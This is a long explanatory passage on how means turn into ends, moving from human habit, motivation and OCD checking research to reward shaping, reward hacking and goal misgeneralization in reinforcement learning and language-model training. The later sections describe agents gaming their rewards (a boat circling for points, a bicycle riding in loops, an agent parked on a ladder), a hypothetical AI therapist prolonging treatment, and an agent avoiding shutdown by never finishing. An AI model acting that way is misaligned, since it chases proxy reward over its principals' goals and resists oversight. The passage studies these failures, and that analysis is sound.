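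The longer training didn't make people press more for the disconnected wrist. Nor did extra training create stronger habits in a version with loud noises instead of shocks, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Each group had at least 24 people, so it's hard to attribute these failures to samples smaller than Tricomi's. But the longer training in the shock experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, which is very short compared with the years over which people lock the same front door.

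*The evaluation of devaluation* raises a different problem, which affects both Tricomi's positive result and the attempts to repeat it. A participant who is full of a snack knows that nobody will make her eat what she earns. She may want to take it home, think that earning more counts as doing well, or press the key because she is bored. Her pressing would then still serve a goal other than the one the researchers had in mind. Removing an electrode is a cleaner way to devalue an outcome, because participants can't save cancelled shocks for later.

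This affects how to interpret studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which makes people feel driven to repeat acts such as checking. In an earlier shock experiment, patients did as well as other people after three trials per signal. After another 30, they made more needless responses than others for the disconnected wrist, which suggested that they form habits faster. De Wit and colleagues now think such results more likely reflect weaker goal-directed control, because extra practice had no detectable effect on healthy people.

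### Changed motives

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Allport (1937) argued that people can come to want for its own sake what was once only a means. He was opposing theories that traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but thought they then become independent, as a tree no longer lives off its seed. He called this independence functional autonomy.

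His examples are mostly from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. A young mother looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours' criticism, but she comes to love him, and the neighbours later criticize her for indulging him.

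McDougall objected that if a means can turn into a motive through use, the skills people use most should motivate them most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that only unfinished skills supply their own motive. A child who is learning to walk does so for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to drive, but once they master the skill, they use it only for other purposes. Art, science and love can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever perfects them.

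This reply gives the theory some content by distinguishing functional autonomy from habit. As an act becomes automatic, a habit should get stronger, but a motive of Allport's kind should fade. Allport admits in a footnote, however, that some people still enjoy walking, or talking for its own sake, long after they have learned how. These exceptions make the prediction hard to test unless someone can say beforehand which skills count as fully learned.

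Allport also cites experiments, but many of them seem to show habits rather than motives. One researcher put an irritant on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month later, the rats were still cleaning their ears much more than other rats, although a microscope showed no irritation. In another experiment, rats kept taking a long path to food for a time even after they had learned a shorter one. It would be odd to say that they had come to value the long path for its own sake. Allport's evidence about interrupted tasks supports his claim better, because people went back to trivial tasks despite considerable opposition. That looks more like a motive, though one that disappears when the task is done.

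He also points out that people tend to be interested in what they do well. This fits the idea that skill leads to interest, but people may also get good at things because they already like them.

### A new motive or a new reason

Allport shows that the sailor who became a banker has lost his original reason for wanting the sea, since he no longer needs a sailor's wages. But Allport doesn't rule out that another reason has replaced it. The banker may miss being young or having the company of a crew. In that case he still wants the sea as a means, but to a different end.

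A researcher could remove the suspected reasons one at a time, as in the earlier test of Ngo's view, where the runner's club switches to cycling. The banker could meet his old crew at a hotel one weekend and sail alone on another. If he is restless after the reunion but not after sailing, he probably wasn't missing the company. He may still have a reason nobody has thought of, so such tests can make it more likely that he wants the sea for itself, but they can't prove it.

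Allport's examples also don't establish the other half of his claim, which is about the past. He says only that the sailor "may have" first gone to sea for a living. If the man loved it from his first day, going to sea was never just a means for him. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow people from the start. A university could assign students at random to one of two compulsory courses and later let them choose freely. If more of them then chose the subject they had already studied, having studied it would have to be the cause. The researchers would still have to separate students who enjoy the subject from those who want to use what they have already learned.

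Schmidtz's aspiring surgeon got her new end deliberately, by looking for a career to care about. The mother in Allport's example came to love her child without setting out to, on his account through "the practice of devotion". Someone might also use this process on purpose.

### Working for points

People can also pursue a means too far without any change in what they ultimately want. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) define a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. It has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want. Their experiments showed that putting a medium between the effort and the outcome can change which option people choose.

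In one experiment, Hsee and colleagues offered students a gallon of vanilla ice cream for six minutes' work or a gallon of pistachio for seven. Someone who likes vanilla at least as much as pistachio should choose the shorter task. Now suppose, with made-up numbers, that the six-minute task earns 20 points, which buy the vanilla, and the seven-minute task earns 30, which buy the pistachio. The work and the ice cream are the same as before, so the same person should still choose the shorter task. But if she attends to the points, the longer task looks better because it earns more of them, and she works an extra minute for a flavour she likes no better.

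Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they describe two others. A medium can create an illusion of certainty when an option with an uncertain outcome pays a fixed number of tokens. For example, a worker may prefer a job that always pays ten raffle tickets because the tickets are guaranteed, even though the prize isn't. A medium can also make diminishing returns look steady. Suppose each hour of work earns ten points, but ten points buy one cinema ticket and 40 buy two. Someone watching her points rise steadily may work three more hours for a second ticket, even if she would have refused a direct offer of one ticket for three hours' work.

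These mistakes resemble the earlier mistake of counting the same safety twice. The points are worth only what they buy, yet they influence the choice as if they had value of their own. This doesn't mean people want points for their own sake. Unlike the rat with its lever, the student would probably lose interest as soon as she heard that the points had expired.

People may also prefer more points because they are following a rule that usually works. More money normally buys anything that less money buys, so people can safely take the larger sum without deciding what to spend it on. In the ice cream example, 30 points buy only the pistachio. If the student could also exchange them for vanilla and keep 10 points for later, choosing the larger number would make more sense.

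### Checking the bag again

Suppose the woman in the station opens her bag to check that her passport is there, closes it, and opens it again a minute later. Earlier, the only drawbacks of a check were the time and risk it involved. Repeated checking may also make her less sure of what she has just seen.

Van den Hout and Kindt (2003), in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, wanted to explain why people with OCD who check things over and over still don't trust their memories. Their argument has four steps:

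1. Repeated checking makes a thing more familiar.
2. People process familiar things by their meaning and pay less attention to how they look.
3. Their memories of the latest check therefore become less vivid and detailed.
4. People distrust memories that lack vividness and detail.

After the first check in the station, the woman might remember seeing a red passport under a scarf. After the tenth, she may remember only that she checked and the passport was there, a memory that is hard to tell apart from that of the ninth check.

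To test this, van den Hout and Kindt had people check a gas stove in an interactive computer animation. Repeated checking made their memories less vivid and detailed, and made them less confident in those memories. *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* concludes that people may check to reduce their doubts, but that checking makes the doubts worse. *Phenomenological validity of an OCD memory model* (2003) describes the result as a spiral in which distrust leads to checking, which leads to more distrust. It doesn't treat a wish for certainty as abnormal in itself, but places the start of the trouble at the point where someone tries to satisfy that wish by checking again.

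The finding that repeated checking makes people trust their memory less has held up well. Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006) reported it again in a follow-up, *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*. In *OCD-like checking in the lab*, van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2019) combined 28 experiments with a total of 1,662 participants and found large drops in memory confidence, vividness and detail.

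In the standard task, however, participants spent noticeably less time on the control condition than on repeated checking, according to a Utrecht University thesis, *Does repeated checking really cause memory distrust?* Some of the difference between the two conditions could therefore come from time or tiredness. This flaw matters less for experiments that vary something else while everyone checks repeatedly. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2015) ran two such experiments in *Automatization and familiarity in repeated checking*, trying to make what people were checking less familiar. A moderate change didn't protect people's memories, but a strong one reduced the damage to confidence and vividness. This supports the first step of the argument.

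Whether the repeated act is a check may not matter much. In *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013), 113 people repeatedly checked or repeatedly used a virtual stove or light bulb, and repeated use, like repeated checking, led them to distrust their memories. We would expect this if familiarity causes the distrust. Their memories also became less accurate, so some of the distrust was justified.

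Checking of this kind is still a means, because the woman opens the bag again to be sure and would happily stop if she were. Cohen and Levesque's rules let an agent drop a goal once it believes the goal has been achieved, but here checking keeps that belief from lasting. Dek and colleagues also found that checking became automatic with repetition, so a person could start checking out of doubt and continue partly out of habit.

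### Rules that become ends

Organisations depend on people following rules even when they can't see the point in a particular case. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that officials who start by following rules as a means can come to value rule-following itself, whatever the situation, over the purposes it was meant to serve. In his words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". He called this the displacement of goals, and argued that it makes an organisation rigid and bad at adapting when its circumstances change.

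His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. Balchen had applied for United States citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization authorities ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone with an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag. The residence rule presumably exists to ensure that new citizens have real ties to the country, and Balchen's absence was little evidence that he lacked them.

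The case shows a rule defeating its likely purpose, but it is weaker evidence about what the officials wanted. They held that they had no authority to treat the American base in Antarctica as American soil. An official might also stick to a rule because he fears for his job or thinks exceptions would lead to favouritism. Such reasons would be instrumental, and some would be good. So an organisation can keep following a rule that no longer serves its goals even if nobody in it values the rule for its own sake.

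The difference matters to anyone trying to change the organisation. If officials follow the rule because they fear punishment, a manager can promise not to punish sensible exceptions. If they have come to value the rule itself, that promise won't help much. A manager could test which explanation is right by making the promise in some offices and not in others.

### Desires that evolution supplied

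In the routes described so far, a person first uses something as a means, but evolution can give people a desire for a means without anyone ever having wanted the end. Sex led to children often enough for a desire for sex to spread. A couple who use contraception want sex, or closeness, for its own sake, so they aren't confused about how to reach their goal. Similarly, a child who reaches for a sweet only wants the sweet.

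It is less obvious why evolution would work this way. An animal that cared only about its number of descendants could work out for itself that it has to eat and drink. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to find out when a learning program does better with a reward for something that is only a means. They distinguish reward from fitness, which measures how well the program's life went. The best reward function is

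r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)],

where h is the history of a program that learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the program might live in.

In their first simulation, the program lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry again one step after it eats, and its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the program can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh, Lewis and Barto compared 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

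| State of the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The program spends nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows matter most, and they differ by a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst, but the size had to be about right. If the penalty was too large, the program kept itself well watered and didn't eat often enough. A built-in desire for a means can therefore help an agent, but it can also harm the agent if it is too strong.

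Even without this penalty, a program rewarded only for eating could eventually learn, using the Bellman equation, that water is valuable. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues say that rewarding fitness alone is enough if the program lives long enough, its environment stays the same, and it can learn the best policy. Rewarding the means helps when one of these conditions fails.

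A short or changing life is one such case. In a second simulation, the program had to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized a hungry program slightly less when a box was half open. Programs with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which would have seemed pointless to an observer who saw only that half, but they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Programs rewarded only for eating had to start learning to open boxes at that point.

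A program's reasoning can also be too limited to find the value of the means. In a third simulation, a bird looked for a worm that was at the end of one of three corridors. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached the end of that corridor. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, but the bird planned as if worms stayed where it had found them before. The table gives the average number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

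| Reward for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

The bird that wanted only worms did far worse than one that wanted nothing, because it got stuck looking in the wrong place. The successful bird's taste for novelty made up for its bad model of where worms appear. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly argue that if people fully understood how the world works, a desire for as many descendants as possible would serve reproduction best. Because people don't, valuing eating and sex directly helps them reproduce.

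These results show that rewarding a means can be an advantage, but they don't show how human desires arose. Singh and colleagues chose what the rewards could depend on and then searched the possibilities, without simulating reproduction. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated natural selection more closely. Its programs needed energy to live longer and have more offspring, and each inherited its parent's reward function with random changes. Rewards for food evolved without anyone selecting them by hand.

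### Fixation, persistence and new ends

Goal fixation is sticking to a subgoal that no longer serves the larger goal or anything else the person wants, and that the person doesn't want for its own sake. The mother in Allport's example isn't fixated in this sense, even though caring for her son no longer protects her from the neighbours' criticism. She now wants him to do well for his own sake, so she isn't making a mistake about means.

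Suppose a man began walking to work along a canal because it was the quickest way, and he still does, though a new bridge has made another route ten minutes shorter. If he has heard about the bridge but hasn't tried it, he may be sensible to persist, because his route works and comparing routes takes time. If he has come to love the canal, he has acquired a new end and accepts the extra ten minutes for its sake. If he knows the other way is quicker, wants to arrive sooner, gets nothing from the canal walk and still takes it every morning, he is fixated, probably through habit.

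His behaviour is the same in all three cases, so only a change in his circumstances can distinguish them. For example, somebody could walk the new route with him once, so that trying it is no longer an obstacle. The sensible man will then switch, and the man who loves the canal won't, unless he is in a hurry. The man with the habit may agree that the new route is better but walk by the canal again the next time without meaning to.

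A new end can still be a bad one to have. Allport describes a businessman who is already secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. If the man also cares about his health and family, he has reason to want his work to matter less to him, even though he now pursues it for its own sake. The mother also sacrifices a lot, as her son keeps draining her resources, but she may judge that he is worth it.

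People's own judgement does not always settle whether a new end is worth having. Allport's examples of people who become what they once pretended to be include a hostess who grows fond of a role she used to find irksome and a prisoner who comes to love his shackles. Both might sincerely say that they are content. The hostess could presumably have left, so her staying is some evidence that the role suits her. The prisoner's staying is no such evidence, because he is locked in. Unlocking the door would test his attachment better than asking him about it, though he might still stay because he was afraid of what was outside.

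## What goes wrong when an artificial agent is rewarded for subgoals

Singh, Lewis and Barto compared thousands of reward functions to find how much reward a simulated agent should lose for being thirsty. A designer who rewards an agent for a subgoal usually has to guess the amount, and some well-known guesses have led agents to pursue the subgoal forever.

### Why designers reward the steps

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, describes a program that learned to balance in a simulation. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. At each step it received information such as the tilt of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. In the first 151 attempts of one run, its longest ride was 7 metres. On average it fell about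 500 times before it could keep its balance.

Learning was slow partly because the punishment was a single number. If the program turned slightly to the right and fell, the number didn't indicate whether it should have kept straight or turned harder. The punishment also came late, so after a left turn, a right turn and a fall, either turn could have been the mistake.

A program with a distant goal can have a worse problem, because it may never reach it by accident. Suppose the goal takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. A program choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. If it also gets a small reward for each correct choice, it can learn the first one within a few tries and go on to the second. Adding rewards like these to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

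One advantage of rewarding only the result is that the trainer doesn't need to know how to do the task. Randløv's example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself. It handled one opening position differently from the experts, and a later analysis found that its way was better. Rewarding it for playing like an expert would have taught it the worse move.

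### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it was rewarded for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. Later accounts, including Marklund and colleagues', describe it as circling the goal, but in the quoted passage it circled the starting point.

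OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the program still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

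Randløv and Alstrøm chose their reward to help with learning, while OpenAI's researchers used a score that the game already had and assumed that it would reflect progress in the race. Both programs were good at getting the reward they were given, so more training wouldn't have helped. They were rewarded for the same progress again on each lap, much as adding up the values along a chain of means counted one woman's safety twice.

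### Taking back the reward for going back

Klassen uses a small example to show what went wrong with the bicycle. The program moves along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row costs 1, and the final move into the goal pays 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move to the right along the row. A move to the right and back again then earns

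(−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1,

so the program can go back and forth for as long as it likes and gain 1 each time.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, offered a general remedy. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, with no discounting, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still adds 3, but a move to the left now takes 3 away. Going right and back earns

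(−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2,

which is what it cost before the designer added anything. On a longer loop through A, B and C, the additions are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so circling earns nothing extra.

The γ in the formula matters when the program discounts later rewards. Suppose A has a potential of 0, B has a potential of 10, and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but this comes one step later, so it counts as −9 and the two cancel. Without the γ, the program would gain 10 and then lose 10 a step later, which counts as a loss of 9, so it would come out ahead by 1 on every round trip.

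The additions don't change the best policy even when the program isn't going in circles. In the long run they add up to −Φ(s), where s is the starting state, whatever the program does afterwards. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the task ends, the final state should have a potential of zero for this to work. In Klassen's row, the reward for the last move is then 100 − 9 = 91, and the total for the whole ride from the first position is 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping.

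Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any other kind of reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. So the bicycle's reward could have been harmless in an environment where the bicycle couldn't turn round.

A potential can reward subgoals as well as distance. In one test task, a program had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. Klassen gives the potential as

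Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state includes a record of the flags collected so far, so the program can't earn the 8 again by returning to the same place.

The ideal potential is the value of each state, because then the program needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew all the values would hardly need to train the program. In practice she has to estimate them, and a poor estimate can slow learning even though it doesn't change which policy is best. The method also assumes that the original reward is right, which becomes a problem when trainers have to infer the reward from people's choices.

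### A definition of conflation

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. This is plausible for the boat, since anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. But people's choices often reflect what they expect to happen later as well as what they enjoy now. When Alice chose vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that recorded a high reward for vegetables would have mistaken a means for an end.

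Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value. Let r be the true reward of each state, V* its value under the best policy, and r̂ the proxy, meaning the reward that the agent actually learns from. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. When it is 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value, and when it is 1, the proxy is simply the value. The numbers c and k are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends.

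Their agent runs forever, and its designer wants the highest average reward per step. The value of a state is then the total amount by which the rewards that follow it are expected to exceed or fall short of that average.

### Three states and a trap

Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state. If it tries to leave, it reaches an instrumental goal with a small probability and otherwise stays where it is. From the instrumental goal it can move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and is sent back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

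In the following case, the probability of leaving the common state is 1/100 and M is 20. The values are measured from the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

The best policy is to keep moving. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one at each of the two goals, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step. This matches the formula Marklund and colleagues derive for the best average, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), where ε is the probability of leaving the common state.

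An agent trained on the proxy compares different numbers:

proxy reward for the full cycle = (0 + 1 + 20)/102 ≈ 0.21 a step

proxy reward for staying at the instrumental goal = 1 a step

So it goes to the instrumental goal and stays there. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst average possible in this environment.

The proxy is wrong about only one state, and by only 2 units. But the agent can spend all of its time at the instrumental goal and at most about 1% at the terminal goal, so a small error in the instrumental goal's reward outweighs the terminal goal's large reward. By the definition above, the proxy's degree of conflation is about 0.10, and about 0.06 would have been enough to cause this.

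Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram in which the probability of leaving the common state is 1/15 and M is again 20. With these values, the proxy in the table wouldn't trap the agent, because a cycle takes 17 steps and earns 21/17 ≈ 1.24 a step, which is more than 1. To trap it, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal would have to be above 1.25, and the degree of conflation about 0.13.

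Their first theorem is that any degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The proof shows that an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are sufficient. For a β of 0.1, that means an ε below 1/30 and an M above 900. These limits are cautious, since an M of 20 was enough in the worked case. But with M at 20, a degree of conflation below 0.05 never traps the agent, however hard the common state is to leave. The theorem therefore applies to very slight conflation only when the terminal goal is worth far more than the penalty incurred in reaching it.

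### How a program can learn value as reward

The second theorem explains where such a proxy could come from. Trainers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. A program then looks for the rewards that best explain the answers. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, it assumes that people compare only the rewards inside the clips:

P(choose the first clip) = σ(total reward in the first − total reward in the second)

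Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 0.5 and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1.

Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also add the value of the state where each clip ends. If each question compares two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and the program has unlimited answers, then the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant. This is because both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels, and people's choices depend only on the difference in value between the two end states. The program can match those choices only by giving the end states rewards that differ by the same amount.

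In the worked case, people would rather see the agent reach the instrumental goal than stay in the common state, because the instrumental goal is one step from a reward of 20. The learned rewards for the three states would be 0, 18.6 and 19.8. The agent would then receive 18.6 a step by staying at the instrumental goal, but only about 0.38 a step by completing the full cycle.

The third theorem puts the pieces together. If a program learns its reward in this way in the three-state environment, the agent ends up with an average of −1 whenever

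M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

In the worked case, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The full cycle is worth making only if M is above 1, so almost any terminal goal worth reaching meets the condition. This result is stronger than the first theorem's because the conflation of reward and value is complete here. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues say this also leads to severe misalignment, but the third theorem covers only single-step clips.

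At the instrumental goal, the learned numbers correctly rank the terminal goal (19.8) above staying put (18.6). An agent that always moved to the next state with the higher number would follow the best policy. The agent goes wrong when it adds the numbers up over time, as if it received another 18.6 at every step.

### Ladders and patients

Marklund and colleagues think that an environment is vulnerable when it has two properties:

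- Some states pay a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but they pay well below the average reward.

Their main example from practice is *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which Kulkarni and colleagues' program learned to fetch a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, including this one, with learned rewards. To finish the level, the player has to use a ladder on the way to the key. Finishing ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stand on the top rung indefinitely. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays at the top.

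This closely resembles the three-state trap, but it is one agent in one game, and a learned reward that was too high at the top of the ladder for some other reason would have produced the same video. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in *Private Eye*, where the agent moves left and right below a window instead of jumping up to catch a suspect. Sometimes it does jump and misses, which suggests that it also gets learned reward for nearly catching him. They treat the reward for near misses as a separate problem from conflation.

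Their other examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A program that learned its reward from choices between therapy transcripts might give a high reward to the one-minute exercise. A cured patient leaves, so the program would get more reward by repeating short exercises indefinitely. Its provider would presumably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues expect another subgoal could then cause the same problem.

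They also describe an unusual way an agent could come to avoid being switched off. The usual argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal. Here, people want the agent to shut down, and the reward learned from that wish gives the agent credit for steps towards shutting down. If the agent can repeat those steps, it earns more reward by never finishing.

### What the theorems leave open

The first and third theorems are about one environment with three states. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work, so nobody can yet conclude that training will fail on a real task just because the task has the two properties. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, though they expect anticipation to influence it heavily.

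The second theorem covers more environments but assumes more about people, who must know the value of every state under the best policy. It also assumes unlimited data. Real people misjudge the consequences of a choice, so a program that learned from them could use mistaken values as its reward. That might weaken the trap or replace it with a different one.

The results also assume that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy and weights all future steps equally. The second assumption matters a lot in the worked case. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the instrumental goal is worth 10 in proxy reward and moving on each time is worth about 20, so the agent keeps moving and the flawed proxy does no harm. With a factor of 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving on only about 41, so the agent stays, with disastrous results. This suggests that the problem could get worse as developers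 train agents to plan further ahead, but it doesn't show how often real rewards contain the flaw.

### Rewarding good decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, reach a more reassuring conclusion, although they too think that people look beyond the reward inside a clip. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, so that two clips of two steps each total −2. If one clip takes the agent to the goal by the best route and the other leaves it two steps further away, most people will prefer the first, although the rewards are equal.

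On their account, people judge how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. The optimal advantage of an action is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. If a program treats this number as its reward, the most it can ever earn is 0, and it earns 0 by always taking a best action. The best policies are therefore the same as before.

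Ng and colleagues' formula gives the same result, on average, when the potential is the true value of each state. In Klassen's row, moving right has an advantage of 0 and moving left has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes one step and needs another to get back. Each move left and back right therefore adds up to −2.

The three-state environment shows why advantage is a safer reward than value. Staying at the instrumental goal is about 1.2 worse than moving on. If the agent is rewarded for the value of each state, the terminal goal earns 1.2 more than the instrumental goal, but the instrumental goal still earns a high reward. Rewarding the advantage of each action instead gives staying a reward of −1.2, so an agent that stays loses 1.2 at every step, while one that keeps cycling loses nothing.

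However, a program that learns from a limited number of choices only gets an approximation. The best action in a state may get a score of 0.2 or −0.3 instead of 0, and the errors can add up around a loop. Knox and colleagues point out that the choices also don't determine the overall level of the scores. If both clips in every comparison have the same length, adding 1.5 to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. In Klassen's row, moving right would then score 1.5 and moving left −0.5, so the agent would gain 1 from every round trip and never need to finish. If all the scores were too low, it would hurry to finish even in a task where it ought to carry on.

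Part of the remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each of those extra steps. In tests on 30 small grid worlds, this brought the scores of the best actions closer to 0, though not all the way.

Knox and colleagues also compared two ways of using the learned scores. An agent could treat them as rewards and add them up over time, or it could take the action with the highest score in each state. The two methods worked equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of the other 75, the researchers could predict which method would do better from the highest total score around any loop. If that total is positive, an agent that adds up rewards keeps going forever, and if it is negative, the agent is driven to finish.

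Marklund and colleagues report that agents trained on approximate advantage did poorly in these experiments. Knox and colleagues' own conclusion is milder: treating advantage as reward is not ruinous on average. In one test, programs even learned faster from approximate advantage than from the true reward. But Knox and colleagues also warn that training frequently introduces an arbitrary bias for or against finishing, and they recommend directly choosing the action with the highest approximate advantage. This is easy in a grid with four moves but much harder when an action is a whole paragraph of text.

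### Language models and their reasoning steps

Knox and colleagues argue that the trainers of ChatGPT and similar systems unintentionally avoided the worst of this problem. They scored each reply and trained the model as if the conversation ended there, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 between turns. A model trained this way has no incentive to keep a conversation in a promising state to collect the same reward again. An agent that learns from rewards spread over hundreds of actions doesn't have this protection.

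When a model solves a problem in several steps, trainers face the same choice. They can reward only the final answer, or they can also reward the steps. Rewarding only the answer gives the model little to learn from when it rarely gets a problem right, and it gives full credit to a bad argument that happens to reach the correct answer.

Rewarding individual steps can recreate the problem with the boat's targets, because an agent can score higher by accumulating rewards for steps than by reaching the goal. In a hypothetical example, a trainer gives 0.1 points for each correct line and 1 point for a correct answer. A clean four-line solution scores 1.4. A 40-line solution that reaches the correct answer scores 5, even if most of its lines are true but irrelevant. Twenty correct lines followed by a wrong answer score 2, which is still more than the clean solution.

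Ng and colleagues' formula suggests rewarding progress instead. The potential could be the model's chance of reaching the right answer from the current line, which the trainer can estimate by having the model finish the problem several times from that point. Suppose the chance is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.5 after a useful line, stays there after a line of padding, and falls to 0.2 after a mistake. Without discounting, the useful line earns 0.2, the padding earns 0, and the mistake earns −0.3, so the model no longer gains from padding, and the negative reward marks the line with the mistake.

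Even a poor estimate of these chances leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the trainer always sets the extra reward to the difference between two potentials and sets the potential to zero at the end. The extra rewards then add up to the same total for every solution to a given problem. If a grader scores each line separately, the scores need not cancel, and a model can get more reward by writing the kind of line that the grader overrates. The safer method takes more computation, because 20 trial completions from each line of a 40-line solution mean 800 completions for one attempt at one problem. Trainers with limited computing power have to decide whether those would teach the model more than 800 fresh attempts, which depends mainly on how often it already gets the answer right.

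## How training can turn a means into an end

A trainer can reward exactly the right result and still get an agent that pursues a step toward that result for its own sake. If the means and the end nearly always occur together during training, an agent that wants the means will earn about as much reward as one that wants the end, so training won't favour either.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent that walks efficiently to the wrong place in an unfamiliar maze has misgeneralized its goal, whereas one that gets stuck in the corners has lost some of its skill.

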